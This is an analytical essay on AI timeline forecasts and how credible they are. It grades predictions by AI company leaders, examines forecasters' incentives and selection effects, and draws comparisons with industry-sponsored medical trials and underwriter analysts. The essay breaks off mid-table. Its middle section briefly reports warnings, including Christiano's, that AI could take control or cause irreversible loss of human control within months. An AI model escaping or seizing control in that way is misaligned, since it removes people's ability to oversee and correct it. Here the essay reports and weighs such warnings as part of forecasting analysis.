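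Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can take part, expect general AI sooner. On 26 July 2026, the site showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, each based on 1,800 to 1,900 people. The later date is for a harder test that includes some robotics. Both forecasts predate METR's assessment of Anthropic. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who find AGI plausible may be more likely to answer these, so the gap between 2032 and the panel's 2050 could be due to who answered as well as how AGI was defined.

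### Why people in the industry might expect AI sooner

The closest thing to a comparison of forecasts by employer is a survey by the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises for investors. It covered 27 AI industry specialists, 25 AI policy experts, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI experts (industry and policy combined) thought rapid progress by 2030 somewhat more likely than the superforecasters did, and so did the public, which has no financial stake in the answer. Opinions varied widely within each group.

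The industry specialists stood out more on the economy, where they alone expected growth above 4% a year if AI progress turned out to be rapid. Klement suspects that this partly reflects "talking your own book", investors' term for promoting what you own. But with only 27 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The survey also covered scenarios for 2030 rather than arrival dates, so we can't tell from it how many years earlier industry staff expect AGI.

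Even the survey's overall message depends on which scenario a reader picks. Klement concludes that the economic impact will be moderate at best. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports on what appears to be the same survey but stresses that growth in the fastest scenarios could reach levels not seen since the Second World War.

If industry staff do expect faster progress, it might be because they know more, since they see models and results early. In that case, outsiders' forecasts should move towards those of insiders whenever a company publishes its internal data, and insiders should be more accurate on questions that resolve soon.

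Another possibility is that people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company. Imagine 1,000 researchers, half of whom expect AGI before 2035. If 30% of the early half take jobs at AI companies and only 10% of the late half do, the companies end up with 200 researchers, of whom 75% expect AGI before 2035. Among the 800 who stay outside, the share is 44%. This large gap arises without anyone learning anything new or saying anything they don't believe.

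Financial interest could produce the same gap. People whose shares gain value when AI looks imminent may exaggerate in public, or may sincerely overestimate the strength of the evidence for fast progress. Deliberate exaggeration should be smaller in an anonymous survey than in an interview, but sincere bias would appear in both, so it is much harder to detect.

A survey could separate these explanations by asking the same people for their dates before they join an AI company, while they work there and after they leave. If people already gave early dates before joining, self-selection would explain those dates. If their dates moved earlier after they joined, the cause could be information or self-interest, and their accuracy on short-term questions would help show which. A single survey comparing industry with academia can't separate these explanations, however many people it includes.

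### How well the independent forecasters did

Superforecasters have no particular reason to hype AI, but they have a poor record of predicting its progress. Williams notes that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, a group of them gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

This miss fits a pattern, although on its own it could be bad luck, since an event with a true chance of 2.3% happens about once in 43 tries. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd found that his own predictions from March 2025 were also too slow.

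The errors on different questions are related, so they count for less than the same number of independent mistakes. Anyone who expected AI to improve slowly would have been wrong about mathematics, coding and time horizons. Eighteen months of fast progress also make everyone who always predicts fast progress look good. If progress stalled for the next 18 months, the ranking of forecasters could reverse without anyone having changed their method.

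Careful outsiders went wrong by assuming that next year would look much like this one. That assumption is usually a good start in politics, and superforecasters earned their reputation largely on questions of that kind, but it works badly when a quantity doubles several times a year. Independent forecasters have no product to promote, which removes one source of error, but they don't know what the next model can do as a result of being independent. Even the published researchers in AI Impacts' survey, who knew the field well, had a forecast date that moved 12 years from one round to the next.

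Superforecasters may have learned from their mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 round, they gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and the eight-hour time horizon. In Karger's survey they were still the more conservative group, so the change isn't uniform.

Some people who expected fast progress did much better. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario for AI up to 2026, which Williams thinks has held up surprisingly well. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026) credits him with anticipating the spread of chatbots and the importance of letting models compute for longer before answering. This is a real achievement, but people now read his scenario partly because it turned out well. If a hundred people had written scenarios in 2021, the best would look impressive even if they had all been guessing.

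### Forecasts after METR's assessment

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled changed several well-known forecasts in November 2026, including a large change to the AI Futures Project's. In the group's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research in 2027. By January 2026, eWeek reports, the group had pushed its forecast for autonomous AI research back to the early 2030s and put superintelligence at around 2034.

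Its dates then started moving earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons had grown faster than he expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines only slightly.

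In November, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All six contributors agreed. Lifland's earlier median was around 2030, and Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching the milestone before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

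They estimated that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is about what METR's ratio of 1.9 gives if AI accounts for 80% of the increase. They then forecast the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
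| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's main model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

These methods agree, but most of them use METR's assessment or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those would affect several rows at once. With METR's lower ratio of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, the same 80% share would put AI's contribution at about 1.3 rather than 1.7.

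The forecasters' model had also given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive. Such a surprise can mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement was too high. In the update, the forecasters mostly explore how the model might have been wrong, and they say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about that.

Research taste, the ability to pick ideas worth pursuing, is another weak point. In the typical run that matches the 1.7, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the two rejected NeurIPS papers, or with METR's finding in November that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful. The agents behind the papers used an older model, but METR's test included newer ones. AI might have sped Anthropic up mainly through engineering. Progress could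 then slow as the engineering gains run out, before AI is good at choosing what to try.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had something close to one by the end of 2028. He complains that much of the evidence was available months earlier, so many of the November changes were overdue corrections. Mowshowitz says Patel also updated his timelines after the report.

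Christiano is more alarmed. He told Patel that AI is on course for very rapid progress and could take control within 6 to 12 months. METR's report can't have started his worry, because Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that by 10 September Christiano had already warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But such a warning isn't a median forecast. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 10% chance of happening within six months should be very worried, even though they should expect it not to happen in that time.

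These forecasters fall somewhere between company researchers and outsiders. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, although he was speaking personally. Cotra, who calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, works at METR and is married to Christiano, according to Mother Jones. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at AI companies. People who want the companies to slow down are unlikely to exaggerate AI's progress to help sell it, but campaigners for a slowdown have their own reason to stress early dates. Forecasters who read the same report and talk to each other also provide much less evidence than the same number working independently.

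Mother Jones adds that even in this community, most people think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. The AI Futures Project also published its update before OpenAI released its figures on 18 November, which showed much less acceleration than METR had found at Anthropic. Even allowing for the different baselines, an industry-wide forecast based mainly on the company with the larger speed-up is likely to be too early. If 2027 ends with neither a superhuman AI researcher nor a serious slowdown, the group will have been wrong on a question it defined itself, and this will be clear long before anyone can check a forecast for 2050.

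## How past predictions from AI companies turned out

People at AI companies have been naming dates for years, and enough of those dates have passed for others to start checking them.

### Which predictions can fail

People can grade a prediction only if the speaker made it in public, gave a deadline and described an outcome that others can check. They have to use the original wording, because speakers and critics both tend to remember the version that suits them.

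Many well-known statements fail this test. *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor's yearly collection of forecasts, reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said AI would be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026, which no test could confirm. Predictions of slow progress often have no deadline. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022, LeCun, then at Meta, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Later language models answered such questions easily. Even if they had kept failing, his prediction couldn't have been confirmed, because the next model might always have succeeded.

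Judging forecasters only by their most memorable predictions also distorts their record. Suppose 100 employees guess when AI will pass some test, and their errors average zero. If journalists quote only the ten earliest dates, nearly every quoted prediction will be too early, although the group was right on average. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded, nine overestimated AI. One was partly right, a sceptical forecast by Marcus was right, and Taylor's own was too sceptical. Taylor warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely than others to expect impressive AI. Todd, whose comparison included superforecasters and the public, found that most people had underestimated progress.

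Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing a fixed list of predictions every year and grading all of them, which AI companies could easily do. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 forecasts this way since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* does something similar for a single scenario.

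### Ten predictions

These ten are mostly famous statements, so they share the bias towards bold claims.

| Speaker and employer | Made | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by November 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Models still failed at much that people do well | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2025 | Superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | None | Almost certainly wrong |
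| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Programmers used agents, with unclear effects on output | Half right |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | About 50% at Anthropic that October | Wrong |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Not yet | Open |
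| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | April 2025 | AI writes most of the code for Meta's AI work in 12 to 18 months | October 2026 | AI writes most code at major AI companies, according to Amodei | Probably right |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic | 2025 | Models work alone for "full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | A 12-hour time horizon for a model released in February | Right on METR's tasks, at 50% success |
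| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2025 | "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" | 2028 | Not yet | Open |
| Yann LeCun, Meta | 2025 | World models become the dominant design in three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | Language models still dominate | Open |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An AI research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI declared success | Right by OpenAI's own measure |

Altman's prediction in his essay *Reflections* shows that a claim about what AI can do can come true even if the claim about its effects doesn't. By late 2025 many programmers were using agents. But in October Michigan Public (2025) reported that many software engineers found AI handy for small throwaway tools and saw no lasting gain in efficiency. METR's trial with programmers during the same months couldn't rule out that the tools saved no time.

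### Ninety percent of whose code?

At a public Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said he expected AI to write 90% of "the code" in three to six months and that it "may" write essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the claim with "what we are finding", which suggests he meant Anthropic's, but he was answering a question about jobs in general.

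| Code that counts | Share written by AI | Verdict at the September 2025 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | About 90% in October 2025 | Right |
| All of Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Close |
| All of Anthropic, merged code only | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Wrong |
| Google | 75% in 2026 | Wrong |
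| All software | Unknown | Probably wrong |

The October figures are estimates from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees. Anthropic published the May figure in *When AI builds itself*, and Google reported its own share.

Most listeners would have understood "the code" to mean code that people keep and use, at Anthropic or more widely, and by that reading Amodei was wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reached the same conclusion soon after the deadline, though it acknowledged that the share is hard to measure across whole industries.

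Amodei stood by his prediction. In September 2025 he said AI was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he called the 90% figure "absolutely true" within the company, but added that it applied to many teams but not uniformly. Early in 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the prediction had come true at Anthropic. Yet the company's figure for that May was only "over 80%". He may have been counting code that never gets merged. It's also possible that the true share in May was close to 90%. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2024, so if they still wrote as much by hand as they did then, AI's share would have been 87.5%.

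Amodei was much better at predicting the direction of change. In the same week as his prediction, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected AI to write 20% to 30% of code, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's figure of 50% that October was nearer to Krishna's range than to Amodei's 90%, but by the following May the share was within 10 points of Amodei's number and at least 50 points above Krishna's range. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a technology blogger who had expected the prediction to look laughable after a year concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code by then. The blogger's main criticism was that Amodei's remarks were too facile.

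One miss of this kind is weak evidence against a forecaster. Redwood Research interprets "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of a miss. A sceptic who had put the chance of a miss at 80% would have given the actual outcome 2.3 times as much probability. That is a modest advantage, and the sceptic would need several like it to show better judgement. Redwood was more worried that Amodei wouldn't admit the miss.

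The share of code is also a poor guide to how much AI helps. If AI writes 90% of the lines, people may be writing as many as before while the total has grown tenfold, or the total may be unchanged while people write a tenth of what they used to. The share also doesn't measure the code's value. Redwood guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Amodei told Patel that 90% of lines was "a very weak criterion", far short of AI doing 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, and further still from companies needing 90% fewer engineers.

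### OpenAI grades its own intern

Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the company could fail outright at the 2028 goal. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal, which it had set and defined itself, based on its own measurements.

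*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern in March as a system for tasks that take a person a few days, so the definition at least came before the result. But the definition is lenient. The system has to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, "including" some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set no minimum success rate and no limit on human help, so an agent that finished one three-day task in ten, with several corrections, would arguably qualify.

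Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns shorter work. On tasks that take a person four to eight hours, over half of its agents' successes in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents succeeded on 35 tasks and failed on 65, with another 50 uncertain, the published success rate would be 35%, but the true rate would be 23% if all the uncertain tasks were failures.

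Some of the other evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. As eWeek points out, that measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Failed work counts as much as successful work. The decline of office hours is more convincing. Several teams used to hold them to help colleagues fix broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 until one team stopped holding them. Researchers would hardly have stopped coming if the agents' answers were useless.

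In METR's November tests, the best models could finish clearly scored tasks that take a person about a working week, which gives OpenAI's claim some outside support. OpenAI therefore probably did have an AI intern by its own definition, even if the system needed correcting, since human interns do too. The verdict on the 2028 goal would be far more credible if OpenAI agreed on a set of tasks and a pass mark with outsiders now and let them do the grading.

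### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is the most relevant to the singularity, and its deadline is only months away. The company defines powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital tool people use, work alone for hours, days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment.

The forecast became firmer as Anthropic publicised it. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) referred to the essay in telling the White House that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its announcement of that submission also referred to the essay, but said "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Four days after the submission, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei expected models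 as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in two, three or maybe four years, with 70% or 80% confidence. That range runs to March 2029. In June, Clark (2025), in *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, told Congress that powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027. The table gives the exact words because critics can quote the firmest version and defenders the loosest.

In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. The forecast counts as false if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't do virtually all AI research without people. For the forecast to hold, Redwood estimated that AI inside Anthropic would need to manage most day-long engineering tasks by March 2026, most two-week tasks by June, and most tasks lasting many months by September.

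METR's result of about one working week falls between the March and June milestones, at roughly the level expected for early May. METR published it in November, so AI was about half a year behind the milestones. The true lag is probably larger, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work at an AI company. However, the milestones are Redwood's reconstruction, not Anthropic's own.

Progress has been slower than Anthropic's forecast required, but the alternative forecast from Redwood, a critic of Anthropic's, was too slow. Redwood extended METR's older trend and expected the best models at the end of 2026 to complete 16-hour tasks half the time and 3-hour tasks 80% of the time. By Naam's figures, Claude Mythos Preview could already complete 4-hour tasks 80% of the time in May.

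In its submission to the White House, Anthropic also made a forecast that outsiders can check more easily. It projected that by 2027, training one frontier model would take computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. Huang has said that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips trained GPT-6 Astra. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 0.2 gigawatts, so power use would have to rise about 25-fold in about a year to reach five gigawatts.

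In June 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling continued for only a year or two longer, which moves his date back to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Clark, by contrast, announced in October that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He meant that there was now convincing evidence that it had begun, because AI was starting to speed up the research that leads to better AI. That is a much weaker claim than the March 2025 forecast of systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, so it wouldn't confirm the forecast even if it were true.

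### Older forecasts by type of speaker

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known comparison of experts with other forecasters. It collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, which most often put it 15 to 25 years away, and reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong because they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. As a result, I. J. Good and four other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

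| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Researchers who worked on AGI, the closest equivalent to today's company researchers, were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. Either better information or self-selection could explain the gap. Armstrong warns that the data are sparse. They also measure only how far ahead people predicted AGI, not how accurate those predictions were.

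Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. But famous predictions may not represent what experts thought. Several public predictions from before 1980 gave dates that were too early, whereas a survey that Donald Michie ran in the early 1970s suggests that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

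AI Impacts notes that old and new predictions put AI a similar number of years away, which is weak evidence that forecasters paid little attention to new developments. Legg has instead kept his date near 2028 for more than a decade. Between 2016 and 2024, the date by which AI Impacts' survey respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task moved 19 years closer to his. But a single outcome in 2028 won't be enough to tell whether 50% was the right probability for Legg's date.

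### Early dates and narrow successes

Seven of the ten predictions in the table now have a grade. Three were right, at least if read generously, and Altman's was half right. The other three, which all put AI advances too early, were wrong or almost certainly will be.

The predictions that came true were about narrow skills, such as working alone for eight hours or writing code inside an AI company. Musk's failed predictions were that AI would surpass people altogether. Predictions about AI's effects on the world also did worse than predictions about its capabilities. By the summer of 2026 AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, yet Demirer and colleagues found that AI had raised software releases by only 30%.

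Nobody knows how to correct a company's forecasts for its past delays. The middle of Amodei's range for the code prediction was four and a half months. If Anthropic reached 90% around May 2026, it took about 14 months, which is nine or ten months late and about three times as long as he predicted. Adding the same delay to Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI moves it from early 2027 to late 2027, while tripling the wait moves it to about 2030.

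With only seven graded predictions, this record would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%, even if the predictions were independent. They aren't independent, because the speakers watch the same trends, work at a handful of companies and mostly talk about coding and agents.

All seven predictions also had deadlines within two years, while people still directed the research. Correctly predicting next year's coding models shows some skill at extending a trend, but predicting what happens after AI takes over the research is a different problem, and nobody has a track record on it.

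## Incentives, and what medicine and finance show about them

Because nobody has a track record of predicting what happens once AI takes over AI research, people often judge company forecasts by what the forecasters stand to gain. What they stand to gain depends on who is speaking and to whom, and some of the most likely biases involve no dishonesty. In medicine and finance, researchers have measured how biased claims are when the people making them have something to gain, but they have not yet done so in AI.

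### Who gains from an early date

An investor who wants a return of 15% a year would value a $100 billion payoff at about $66 billion today if it comes in three years, but only about $12 billion if it comes in fifteen. A company that needs money therefore has a strong reason to promise that powerful AI will come soon. IESE Insight, a business school's publication, reports that companies' financial forecasts are far more likely to be too high when their assets are hard to value. Over long periods, one motive for high forecasts is the need to raise more venture funding. Much of an AI company's value depends on models it hasn't built yet, which are very hard to value. An early date can also attract ambitious recruits and get politicians' attention.

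But predicting early dates can harm a company. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that 46% of voters had a negative view of AI, and that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had asked people to speak about it with more restraint. The week before, a man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Forecasts can also create legal trouble, because a company that publicly predicts dangerous AI within two years will struggle to persuade a court that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

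| Group | Reasons to give early dates | Reasons to give late dates or say little |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Investors, recruits and politicians take more interest | Strict laws, lawsuits and frightened customers |
| Staff who own shares | Their shares gain value if AI looks imminent | Their shares lose value if governments step in |
| Safety researchers at companies | Their work looks more urgent and may get more staff and chips | Public alarm can embarrass their employer |
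| Former employees | Early dates justify leaving and draw attention to new projects | Some may still own shares or want to return to the industry |
| Chip makers | Customers order more chips | Fear of AI could lead to a slowdown |
| Critics | Those who write books about imminent doom look right | Those who doubt language models have staked their reputations, and sometimes companies, on slow progress |
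| Outside evaluators | Alarming findings make their work look important | A company can end their access |

A company can want to look fast to investors and safe to regulators at the same time. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, which would fit a desire to look safe.

Evaluators are in an awkward position because companies control their access. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Anthropic compares such arrangements to bank supervision, but bank examiners work under much stricter standards of independence. METR has disclosed its ties to the companies, and Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright.

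### Errors that need no dishonesty

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company, and that alone can give the company a staff that expects AGI much sooner than outsiders do. Similarly, if investors prefer founders who promise AGI within five years, most of the companies they fund will have leaders who sincerely expect it by then.

Once inside, colleagues see the same internal results and talk to each other all day, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians can calculate how much this reduces the value of agreement. If *n* people are equally good forecasters and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average forecast is as accurate as that of

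n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 colleagues are worth about two independent forecasters, and 1,300 colleagues are still worth only about two. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 colleagues are worth about nine. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI company staff. But when a thousand of them agree, the number matters much less than whether they reached their views separately.

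Company researchers learn from using the best models every day, but that experience can also mislead them. According to Mother Jones, many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, and few outsiders have seen what AI can do on that budget. But company researchers mostly see AI do the work it is best at. Suppose AI makes coding ten times as fast and does nothing else. An engineer who spends 90% of the week coding finishes the same work in 19% of the time, a speed-up of more than fivefold. A manager who spends 10% of the week coding gains about 10%. Both could report their experience honestly and still be wrong about the economy as a whole. The engineer would probably expect too much of AI, and the manager might underestimate how much it speeds up AI research.

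### Whether warnings are marketing

Critics often claim that AI companies talk about danger because it sells. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks warnings of human extinction bring free publicity, convince investors that the technology is powerful, and help companies win regulation against cheaper models that anyone can download. The sales pitch is that an AI capable of destroying humanity must also be capable of handling a customer's paperwork. Serazio (2026) makes a similar case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

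Critics on the left add that talk of extinction is a distraction. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that it draws attention away from the damage AI already does, and Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, considers the companies' effect on the environment the greater threat. Even Altman has accused a rival, Anthropic, of using fear to promote Claude Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

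The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In AI Impacts' survey of published researchers, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. He also points out that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. In 2013, years before Anthropic existed, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Some researchers have also left AI companies and given up valuable shares to warn about the technology.

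Alexander has a strong case that companies didn't invent the danger, but it gives much less support to their timelines. The same survey respondents gave even odds of AI doing every task by 2042, whereas Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027. The two milestones differ and the survey is from 2024, but it suggests that many outside researchers shared the companies' worry without sharing their timelines. Alexander's point about Amodei's early views also doesn't rule out a selection effect, since people who already expected superintelligence were probably more likely to start companies that try to build it.

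Alexander lists Geoffrey Hinton among experts unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. This correction may help Alexander's case. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Hinton left so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. If Google had found such warnings useful, he would have had less reason to leave.

Alexander also thinks that scaring people would be a foolish way to sell a product. In August, Fortune (2026) made a similar point about airlines, which learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising. By the 1930s, according to the historian Richard Popp, they had unwritten rules against any hint of danger. Passengers gain nothing from a plane's risk of crashing, but customers for cybersecurity models want the same skill that makes the models dangerous. A warning about Mythos could therefore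 work as an advertisement, while a warning about a plane couldn't. The airline comparison fits better for an AI that answers a hospital's phones, because the hospital isn't buying a dangerous skill.

The evidence on regulation is mixed. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would slow Anthropic as well as its rivals, so it doesn't look like an attempt to shut out competition. The tighter export controls he supports would mainly hurt Chinese companies. He has given safety reasons for both proposals, and a policy can both protect the public and help the company that proposes it.

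Prospect describes a subtler possibility, in which the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now believes it. That would explain why company leaders sound sincere, but it is hard to test because leaders who believed a myth would say much the same things as leaders who had good evidence. Most warnings are probably sincere, but they can still be mistaken about timing.

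### Company money in medicine

Medicine has the best evidence on claims made by people with a stake in them, because thousands of trials have tested similar treatments with and without company funding. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

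The main results are risk ratios, meaning the share of sponsored studies with an outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome. The last column shows what share of sponsored studies would have the outcome if 60% of the other studies did.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Share of sponsored studies if 60% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness that favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 76% |
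| Conclusions that favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 80% |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 50% |

Lundh and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results but low for the conclusions. The sponsored studies were at least as careful by the usual standards, and were more likely to have satisfactory blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The bias must come from something that standard checks miss. A company might choose a weak treatment for comparison, or mostly sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising.

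The gap between results and conclusions also matters in AI companies' reports. OpenAI's announcement that it had an AI research intern was a conclusion, and readers could judge how lenient its definition of an intern was from the results it reported on success rates and human interventions.

Some later evidence is consistent with this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The reported odds ratio of 2.9 makes this difference sound larger than it is, since 92% is only 1.15 times 80%. The comparison also leaves out trials with no industry funding, so it can't show the full effect of sponsorship.

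Company funding doesn't always inflate results. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, independent researchers found larger benefits than company-funded ones, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. Yet 18 of 19 company-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. The company-funded studies may have found smaller benefits because companies need accurate animal results to decide whether to pay for expensive human trials, even if they prefer favourable conclusions. By the same reasoning, the figures an AI company uses to plan its own spending deserve more trust than those it prepares for the public.

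### Analysts who recommend their banks' clients

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank (the lead underwriter) usually runs the sale. The bank's analysts may then advise investors to buy the shares. They might know more than other analysts because they have studied the company closely, but their bank also earns fees from the company and wants more of its business. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) tested whether superior knowledge or the conflict of interest had the stronger effect on these recommendations.

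They looked at 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991, and found 214 buy recommendations issued within a year of the sale. In the month after analysts at the underwriting banks were first allowed to comment, those at the lead underwriters issued 50% more buy recommendations than other analysts did. The table shows average returns relative to those of similar-sized companies.

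| Period | Recommended by the lead underwriter | Recommended by other banks |
|---|---|---|
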